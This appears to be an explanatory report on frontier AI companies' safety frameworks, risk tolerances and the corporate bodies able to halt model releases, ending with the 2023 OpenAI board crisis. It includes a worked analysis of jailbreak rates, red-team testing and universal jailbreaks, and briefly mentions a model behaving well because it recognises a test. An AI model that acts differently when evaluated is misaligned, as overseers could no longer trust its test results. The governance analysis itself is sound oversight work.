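A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The immaturity of the science therefore cannot fully explain most of the low scores. Governance had the most room for improvement, with a median of 20% compared with 75% for a company that copied the best provisions. For risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerance, such a company would score only 39%.

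Companies scored very low on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each scored 10% on that criterion, Meta for hoping to quantify risks and benefits and the other two for partly quantifying severe harm. No company explained how it would set a tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice or public input. No company set a meaningful numerical standard for safeguards on released models, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

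The companies did much better at describing how they would decide. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their go/no-go decision procedures. A typical framework therefore describes the procedure in some detail but gives little indication of how much risk would lead to a no-go decision, so the executives who run the procedure set the risk appetite each time they use it.

The oversight of those executives varied widely.

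| | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Naver matched OpenAI's 90% for board oversight, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion for an oversight body outside the board, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Only four companies scored above 0% for having an executive risk officer. They were Anthropic and, with 25% each, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere. Even Anthropic's framework left it unclear whether its officer makes decisions or challenges other people's. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, with 50%, and seven companies scored 0%. G42 scored highest for external audit,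 with 90%, because it promised annual checks that it follows its framework. Anthropic promised similar checks, but they cover only whether it follows its procedures, not whether its safeguards work.

These scores rate companies' documents, so a company with careful engineers and a short framework would do badly, while one that ignored its own detailed framework would do well. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had made commitments but didn't judge the quality of those commitments, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that was much too high.

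Some scores depend on the assessors' choices. SaferAI's criteria come from a framework that its own researchers helped develop, and the weights reflect their view of what matters. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The exact rankings therefore deserve little weight. The finding that none of the frameworks states a probability is much firmer, because anyone can check it by reading them.

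Anthropic's scores are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, and Anthropic published five more versions between February and July 2026. Some scores would probably rise. For example, all 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic now lets its formal external reviewers publish anything except confidential information. Its score for promising to pause when safeguards are inadequate would probably fall, since its stricter standards are now mostly recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI has added its Frontier Governance Framework and changed its practices, but it had not announced a replacement for the Preparedness Framework when it designated Astra as Critical.

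### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which risk would be intolerable, which they could define by a model's capabilities or by estimates of risk. Developers have mostly chosen capabilities. A capability threshold might be that a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, while a risk threshold might be that it raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Whether a model that crosses the first threshold would also cross the second depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how good the safeguards are, and how well hospitals and police respond.

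A model can cross a developer's threshold while the catastrophic risk it poses is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. These judgments are consistent because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning.

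The same case shows that capability thresholds can also be hard to measure. One way to meet this threshold is for AI to progress at twice its normal speed, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, so double speed would multiply it by 81. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged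 that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, so a board reading these documents would have needed to know what was measured in each.

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can estimate a model's risk and add safeguards until the estimate is within the threshold, as many other industries do. Or it can choose a threshold first, map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. American nuclear regulators use thresholds in this second way to decide which safety measures are adequate. At an AI company that does the same, engineers work with capabilities and safeguards, but a director can ask what level of risk those were meant to achieve.

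A numerical limit also lets a company compare dangers with one another. If it accepts the same chance of a thousand deaths from a cyberattack as from a pathogen, it can move staff to whichever danger is further over the limit. Without a common scale, it may spend heavily on the danger that is easiest to test. A company with a numerical limit can also avoid locking in safeguards too early, because staff can replace a filter with something better if it keeps the risk equally low. If the company publishes its limit, a change from "1 in 10,000" to "1 in 1,000" is obvious and has to be explained, whereas the company could change what it means by "significant" without telling anyone.

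Numerical limits have drawbacks besides their reliance on unreliable estimates. A precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. General-purpose models are harder to assess than aircraft parts, since the same model may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. Executives may also prefer not to weigh deaths against benefits in public. These are good reasons not to let a number alone settle a decision, as Koessler and colleagues also advise, but they don't justify leaving numerical limits out of the framework.

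Other kinds of limit don't use probabilities. Koessler and colleagues mention rules requiring that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, that a company use the best available technology, or that the people affected consent. The first two would be easier for a developer to adopt than a numerical limit, but the best available safeguards may still be inadequate. The third is impractical because a frontier model exposes too many people to risk to ask them all for consent.

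### A worked tolerance

Suppose a board decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty event. (All figures here are invented.) Staff estimate that 20 groups a year would try to use the model to cause one. Each group would have a 0.1% chance of success with the model's full help and no chance without it.

Without safeguards, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, which is 200 times the limit. The safeguards must therefore stop all but one in 200 attempts, or 99.5%. In general, if *n* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that each succeeds without safeguards and *T* the limit, the safeguards must stop a share of about 1 − *T*/(*np*).

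| Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 99.95% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 99.99% |

The last two rows differ more than they may seem to, because safeguards that stop 80% of attempts let through 2,000 times as many as safeguards that stop 99.99%. Experts could disagree this much in good faith, because nobody has good data on either guess. A manager who wants to launch could also choose the lower guesses and report that a mediocre filter meets the board's limit. Directors who approve a tolerance therefore need to see the guesses as well as the result, and preferably hear from someone who would have guessed differently.

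Changing the tolerance has just as large an effect. With the original guesses, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would require safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, and a tolerance of 1 in a million would require 99.995%. The requirement also depends on each group's chance of success without the model. If that chance were already 0.05%, the model would add only 0.05 percentage points, and stopping 99% of attempts would be enough. By the same reasoning, a developer whose rival already offered equally useful help could conclude that it needed no safeguards.

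The calculation can also be done in reverse to set a capability threshold. If there are 20 attempts a year, the model needs no safeguards as long as it raises each group's chance of success by less than 1 in 200,000. No laboratory test can measure an effect that small. Testers can find out whether novices complete more steps of a laboratory procedure with the model than without it, but experts then have to guess what that means for a real attack.

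An "attempt" in this example is a whole campaign, not a single prompt. If a filter blocks 99.5% of tries, a group that makes 100 independent tries has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. To stop 99.5% of such groups, the filter would have to block about 99.995% of tries, or the developer would have to detect and ban the group early. A company that reports only how often single jailbreaks succeed could therefore greatly overstate its protection.

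Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone publishes a jailbreak that works for all 20 groups and the developer doesn't fix it in time. That alone adds about 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, twice the board's limit, even if the safeguards work perfectly the rest of the time. Theft of the model's weights would have a similar effect. A developer with a very good filter might therefore reduce risk more by improving its security or its response to new jailbreaks than by improving the filter further.

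Showing that safeguards are good enough takes a lot of testing. A red team would need about 600 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 200 gets through. It would need about 30,000 for the 99.99% standard. Both figures assume that the testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and that attackers learn nothing new after release.

The board would also have to decide whether its limit applies to each model or to the whole company. If it applies to each model, a company with five models could accept five times the risk. Even with company-wide limits, if five developers each accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, which none of the five boards had approved.

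## Who can stop a release at each developer

When a safety framework sets no maximum risk, release decisions depend largely on who applies the framework and who can overrule them. At all the major developers, employees gather the evidence and executives make the first decision to launch. The companies differ in who can stop a launch that the chief executive wants and the safety reviewers oppose. OpenAI has a board committee with explicit power to halt a release. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects most of the directors, who can overrule the chief executive. The chief executives of Meta and of SpaceX, which owns xAI, control their companies' shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with them.

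### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the safety evidence before a release and recommends the safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The SAG can therefore advise against a launch but cannot prevent one, and its members work for the chief executive, whose plans they review.

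The next check is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Four months later the company turned it into an independent oversight committee without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Executives brief the committee on safety evaluations before major launches. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which could let directors hear an objection directly rather than only from the executives who rejected it.

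The SSC is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. A separate company, OpenAI Group, sells the models. The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group, but it has special rights, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, to appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time.

This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the plan after reviewing it for about a year. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the agreements require decisions about safety and security to come before financial considerations. According to Stokel-Walker, the California memorandum also says that the Foundation keeps its power to appoint and remove every director, and that the SSC can require changes to safety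 procedures, including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the SSC, told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements also made those powers more secure. OpenAI had granted them in 2024 and could have taken them back, but now it would have to answer to two state governments if it did. That protection could weaken if the states agree to new terms. A critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

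In late 2025 the committee's four members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

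Kolter and Christiano can observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board but do not sit on it. The committee's other three members sit on both boards, so they help oversee the business whose launches they may have to stop. If all five still serve and the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need a vote from one of those three to halt a release.

The Foundation's board had eight members, including Altman, before Christiano joined. If nobody else has joined or left, the five committee members are a majority of the nine. Voting together, they could also replace the directors of OpenAI Group, and the new directors could dismiss Altman.

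If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and Altman decided to go ahead, the Safety and Security Committee would hear about the dispute from Altman's briefing or from the safety teams. The committee could order a delay within days without removing anyone. If executives launched the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the attorneys general could try to hold OpenAI to its agreements.

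It is less clear how an internal deployment would be stopped. The SSC oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, but its best-defined power is over releases, and a model can do harm inside the company before anyone proposes to release it. Executives also have some discretion over what they bring to the committee, because OpenAI promised briefings on "major" releases without defining "major".

The committee also needs staff who are willing to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, raised this problem in a letter to the SSC and the SAG. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the effect on their colleagues, the SSC could keep all its formal powers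 and still hear about fewer problems.

### Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, then decided together whether to proceed. If they decided to proceed, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. Anthropic has since rewritten much of the policy.

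The officer's role is awkward because the officer helps make the decision and is also supposed to ensure that it follows the policy. The officer may also think much as the chief executive does. Sam McCandlish, who first held the post, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in 2024, both founded the company with Amodei. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revised prospectus shows that Amodei, McCandlish and Kaplan each had between 242 million and 246 million shares, including some stock options. Each holding was worth about $20bn at the price in Anthropic's November 2026 public offering. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, but a failed launch would still cost each of them a great deal of money.

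If both approved a launch over the objections of safety staff, the dispute could go to the board. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on this. The directors would have to rely on their general authority over the company, which includes the power to dismiss the chief executive.

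The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Shareholders elect the other three directors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, based on a September draft of the prospectus, lists these as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom Anthropic had yet to name. Daniela, Dario's sister, is the company's president and chairs the board. If those three supported a launch, all four directors elected by the trust would have to vote against it to stop it.

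The trust has no direct power to halt a launch or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it acts through the directors it elects and removes. The trust could urge them to block a release and replace any who refused. That would take longer than an order from a committee, so trustees would need to know about the dispute well before the launch date.

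Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of shares, and only one is for sale to the public. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) and Financial Express describe what each class can vote on.

| Share class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other three directors |
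| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | A few specific matters |
| N | Amazon, Google and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters |

These final terms kept the division of control from the earlier filings. Vonk quotes the prospectus's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google, both large investors in the company, have no general vote either. Investors who wanted a faster launch could complain, sell their shares or refuse new funding, but they could not vote out directors who delayed it.

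The founders hold their single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, where each of the seven has one vote and a majority decides. Four founders can therefore control 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes, so he needs the support of at least three other founders to use this power. Founders can also vote their own Class A shares. The founders' extra votes begin to expire when no more than two founders or their successors remain in the LLC. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause.

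The founders cannot use an ordinary vote to remove the four directors elected by the trust. Those directors can therefore oppose Amodei without depending on Amodei's allies for re-election, while the third shareholder-elected director lacks this protection.

The founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, according to Zvi, a writer who examined the prospectus closely. Employees vote through their Class E shares, whose voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. Those shares expire when the founders' special share does, so Zvi expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

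Employees who work on safety know more about a model's dangers than most trustees do, and might refuse to help the founders overrule a trust that was trying to stop a reckless launch. But employees also gain from commercial success, and many may trust the founders more than the trustees, who are five outsiders they rarely meet. OpenAI's employees supported their chief executive against the board in 2023. The power to overrule the trust would matter most in a long dispute, because a board that wanted to delay one launch could usually do so before founders and employees had organised a vote.

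If Amodei and the responsible scaling officer decided to launch over the reviewers' objections, the trust's four directors could stop them, provided that they heard about it in time and all agreed. If one of the four sided with management, the trust would have to replace that director to stop the launch. Anthropic's check on the chief executive is less direct than OpenAI's, but the trustees have no shares in Anthropic, whereas the foundation that controls OpenAI owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

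### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers rely mainly on management, overseen by an ordinary board, to decide whether to stop a release. Their 2025 frameworks vary in how much detail they give about who approves a release.

Google DeepMind sends its plan for dealing with a dangerous capability to internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. If the lab's chief executive disagreed with these bodies, the dispute could go up to the management of Alphabet, the parent company. If the lab's chief executive wanted to hold back a model that Alphabet's chief executive wanted in Google's products, Alphabet could insist on the launch or appoint someone else to run the lab.

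Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* creates three classes of ordinary shares and gives each Class B share ten votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together have a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes. Neither is the chief executive, so a director who opposed a launch might appeal to them against management, but would have no one to appeal to if the founders disagreed.

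At Meta, senior executives decide whether to release a model after researchers inside and outside the company have assessed the risk. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of its shareholder votes. If he wanted to launch a model over the reviewers' objections, the board could in principle vote to stop it, since a controlling shareholder cannot give directors orders. But Zuckerberg could then replace the directors, so few of them would expect to win a confrontation.

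Activist shareholders at Meta spent years trying to raise child safety at annual meetings, but they did not have the votes to make the company act. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted them, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about the issue. The directors would have had more reason to listen if independent shareholders had held a majority of the votes.

xAI's framework planned to give named employees responsibility for particular risks. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, kept control of the company when it sold shares to the public in 2026. The employee responsible for a risk could object to a launch, but Musk runs the parent company and can outvote its other shareholders. An objector would need to persuade Musk, or hope for help from a regulator or a court.

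Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share classes with those at other companies. In each case, insiders have far more votes than their investment would normally give them. But Zuckerberg and Musk each control a company alone, while Anthropic's seven founders share their special vote and do not elect most of the board.

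Microsoft's framework is the most explicit of the four about who decides. Staff write a recommendation arguing that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then make the final decision. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so the chief executive lacks the votes to remove a director who objects. A majority of the board could stop the launch or dismiss the chief executive, and expect to keep their seats at the next annual meeting if investors agreed with them. Either step would be unusual, because Microsoft has hundreds of products and its board may never discuss a particular model.

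| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision | Who controls the board's election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC, full board | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Safety staff | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board | LTBT for four seats, founders for three |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Internal councils and executives | Alphabet's executives and board | Page and Brin together |
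| Meta | Internal and external researchers | Senior executives | Board | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Executives, ultimately Musk | SpaceX's board | Musk |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance | Chief executive, board | Dispersed shareholders |

A director who has no hope of winning a vote can still ask for more tests, insist that the minutes record their objection or threaten to resign. When a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company must publicly describe the disagreement. This rule now covers Anthropic as well as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX. News that a director had resigned over an unsafe model would alarm customers and regulators, so the threat could win a delay even from a chief executive with majority control. The threat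 works only once for each director, though, and a director who resigns no longer sees what the company does.

### Arguments over the SSC and the LTBT

People who study these bodies disagree about whether they are strong enough. Most doubts about the SSC concern whether directors will use their powers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thought directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In an interview with O'Brien, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter. Calvin wanted the committee to hire its own staff, and warned that the commitments could turn out to be "words on paper".

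Having its own staff would help the committee considerably. Its part-time directors have to judge whether 600 failed jailbreak attempts are enough, or whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Without technical help, they will mostly have to choose between the SAG's opinion and management's. Christiano's appointment gives the committee another member who can examine such evidence personally. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they can verify, and does not present the appointment as an endorsement of the company's safety practices.

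*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published by *AI Lab Watch* in 2024, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not released the trust's detailed rules at the time.

Anthropic's charter later showed that the rules for changing the trust were more complicated. One way to change it required 85% of the general vote, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Another required, among other things, 75% of the votes of most preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually hold. Amending the charter to modify the trust also required the support of at least 75% of the board. On a seven-member board that would mean six directors, so any two of the trust's four directors could have blocked such a change. Investors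 could still have met these demanding conditions if they were united and had the board's support.

Anthropic deliberately included a way for a large majority of stockholders to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes this failsafe and defends the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the unusual dangers of AI. Nobody had tried this kind of trust at an AI company, and a badly designed one with permanent powers might have been impossible to fix.

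Other critics think guardians who can override investors are a danger. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) compares AI developers with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought it. The paper argues that this arrangement harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the guardians' mission. An AI company could have a similar problem if its guardians blocked a fairly safe model and customers moved to a more dangerous one. The paper also argues that Anthropic's earlier structure was better than OpenAI's because, as Fortune explains, a large majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

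The public offering has changed that argument. Public investors cannot reach half of the general vote without the founders, and according to Zvi, the power to overrule the trust lies with the founders and employees. This should reassure people who feared that investors would abolish the trust to speed up a launch, but it is less reassuring for those who worry about the founders' judgement, because the trust is meant to check the founders too.

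The trustees' independence also depends on how they got the job. Frazier called choosing five people for the role "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders helped select the first trustees. People who share the founders' aims may protect the mission from investors, but they may also accept the founders' explanation of why a model is safe. The trust has at least used its power to bring in outsiders. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic credits with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That work has shown him how a heavily regulated industry decides whether evidence of safety is good enough.

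Zvi objects that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic describes it more ambitiously, as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both descriptions are partly true. Trustees experienced in central banking or foreign policy can recognise a chief executive who misleads the board or directors who never ask difficult questions. They are less likely to notice a flaw in a cybersecurity evaluation, and they have no committee like the SSC with direct power over a particular release. The trust's effect on a launch will therefore depend mostly on whether at least one of its four directors can understand the evidence and persuade the other three.

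Neither the SSC nor the LTBT is publicly known to have blocked a release. When O'Brien asked whether the SSC had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's safety requirements. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attributes the decision to the company and quotes its head of safety systems, but does not mention the SSC. The SSC may have played a part, or management may have stopped the model before directors had to intervene.

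A committee that never uses its veto may still influence decisions, because executives will avoid proposing launches they expect it to reject. But a committee that approves everything would also never use its veto. OpenAI could help outsiders distinguish the two cases by publishing how many releases the SSC reviewed, delayed or sent back for more work each year, without having to reveal anything about the models. Anthropic could likewise publish the number of disagreements between its management and the directors the trust elects.

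## What happened when OpenAI's board and chief executive disagreed

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days it agreed to take him back. The directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, including about how OpenAI checked models before release, though they were not trying to stop a particular model. A board that cannot trust its information will struggle to enforce any limit on risk. OpenAI's directors later received their present power to delay a release, which is much weaker than the power to dismiss the chief executive.

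Six people sat on the board at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They depended on the company's executives for most of what they knew about it.

### What the directors knew about releases

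OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling its outside directors. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She gave a fuller account under oath for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her testimony that she first heard of the launch when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Shivon Zilis, a director in 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she has reasons to favour his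 side. But her account agrees with Toner's, and the lack of advance notice seems well established.

The executives may not have thought they were hiding anything important. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and it used a model from a series the company already sold access to. Toner was not surprised that nobody had told her, and in testimony reported by Daily Journal, she said she was "used to" the board not hearing about things. If executives report only the launches they consider major, they have to judge which ones qualify before they know how the public will react.

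Altman testified that after ChatGPT's launch "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", according to Lopatto's coverage of the trial for The Verge. Microsoft, already a partner, invested $10bn in 2023. The outside directors had no chance to discuss the launch, which probably made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, the company that later helped to defeat them.

The other disputes over releases involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety worker at OpenAI, described this at the trial, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk,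 but she wanted the company to follow its safety processes reliably before models became more powerful. Altman did not tell the directors about the deployment, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

The directors could not give Microsoft orders, but if they had known about the breach, they could have told Altman to insist on the joint process or to withhold the next model until Microsoft followed it. It is unclear when Altman learned of the test and whether he thought it too small to report.

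Hagey's sources also say that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. The committee's records should show what it approved, but not whether Altman lied, misremembered or misunderstood. That question matters a great deal when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, but less for controlling risk, because directors who think three features have passed a review when only one has will misjudge the danger whatever the reason.

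The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, is the most confused. Sutskever told the outside directors in writing that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer, thought the model needed DSB review. Murati testified that Altman's and Kwon's statements about a model, apparently this one, did not match, and that she sent it through the DSB to be safe. Musk's lawyer nevertheless argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyer's version was true. If Murati's version is right, the review took place because she checked what Altman had told her, which the outside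 directors had no comparable way to do.

### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible. In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had such a board after several directors left in quick succession.

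Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved, including Kwon. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked why he had not spoken to them, he said it "didn't occur" to him. He suggested several colleagues in the memo for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.

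On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman then quit (Fortune, 2024). Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it", and Lopatto reports that they told him it was too late to stop. The board's public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

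Murati became interim chief executive. Although she had supplied much of the directors' evidence, she testified that she wanted Altman to remain and pressed them for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. McCauley testified that directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup".

Executives warned the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and he disagreed with her. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it and was very unhappy about the idea. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended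 almost at once.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was meanwhile trying to reassure investors. He testified that he became very concerned when the people leaving OpenAI began to talk about starting a new company, Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He wanted Altman and Brockman to join Microsoft instead, so that he could "hang onto the band". The great majority of the staff, more than 700 employees including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors resigned.

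On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. The departing directors won one concession, an outside investigation they had demanded as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

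### Whether safety was the reason

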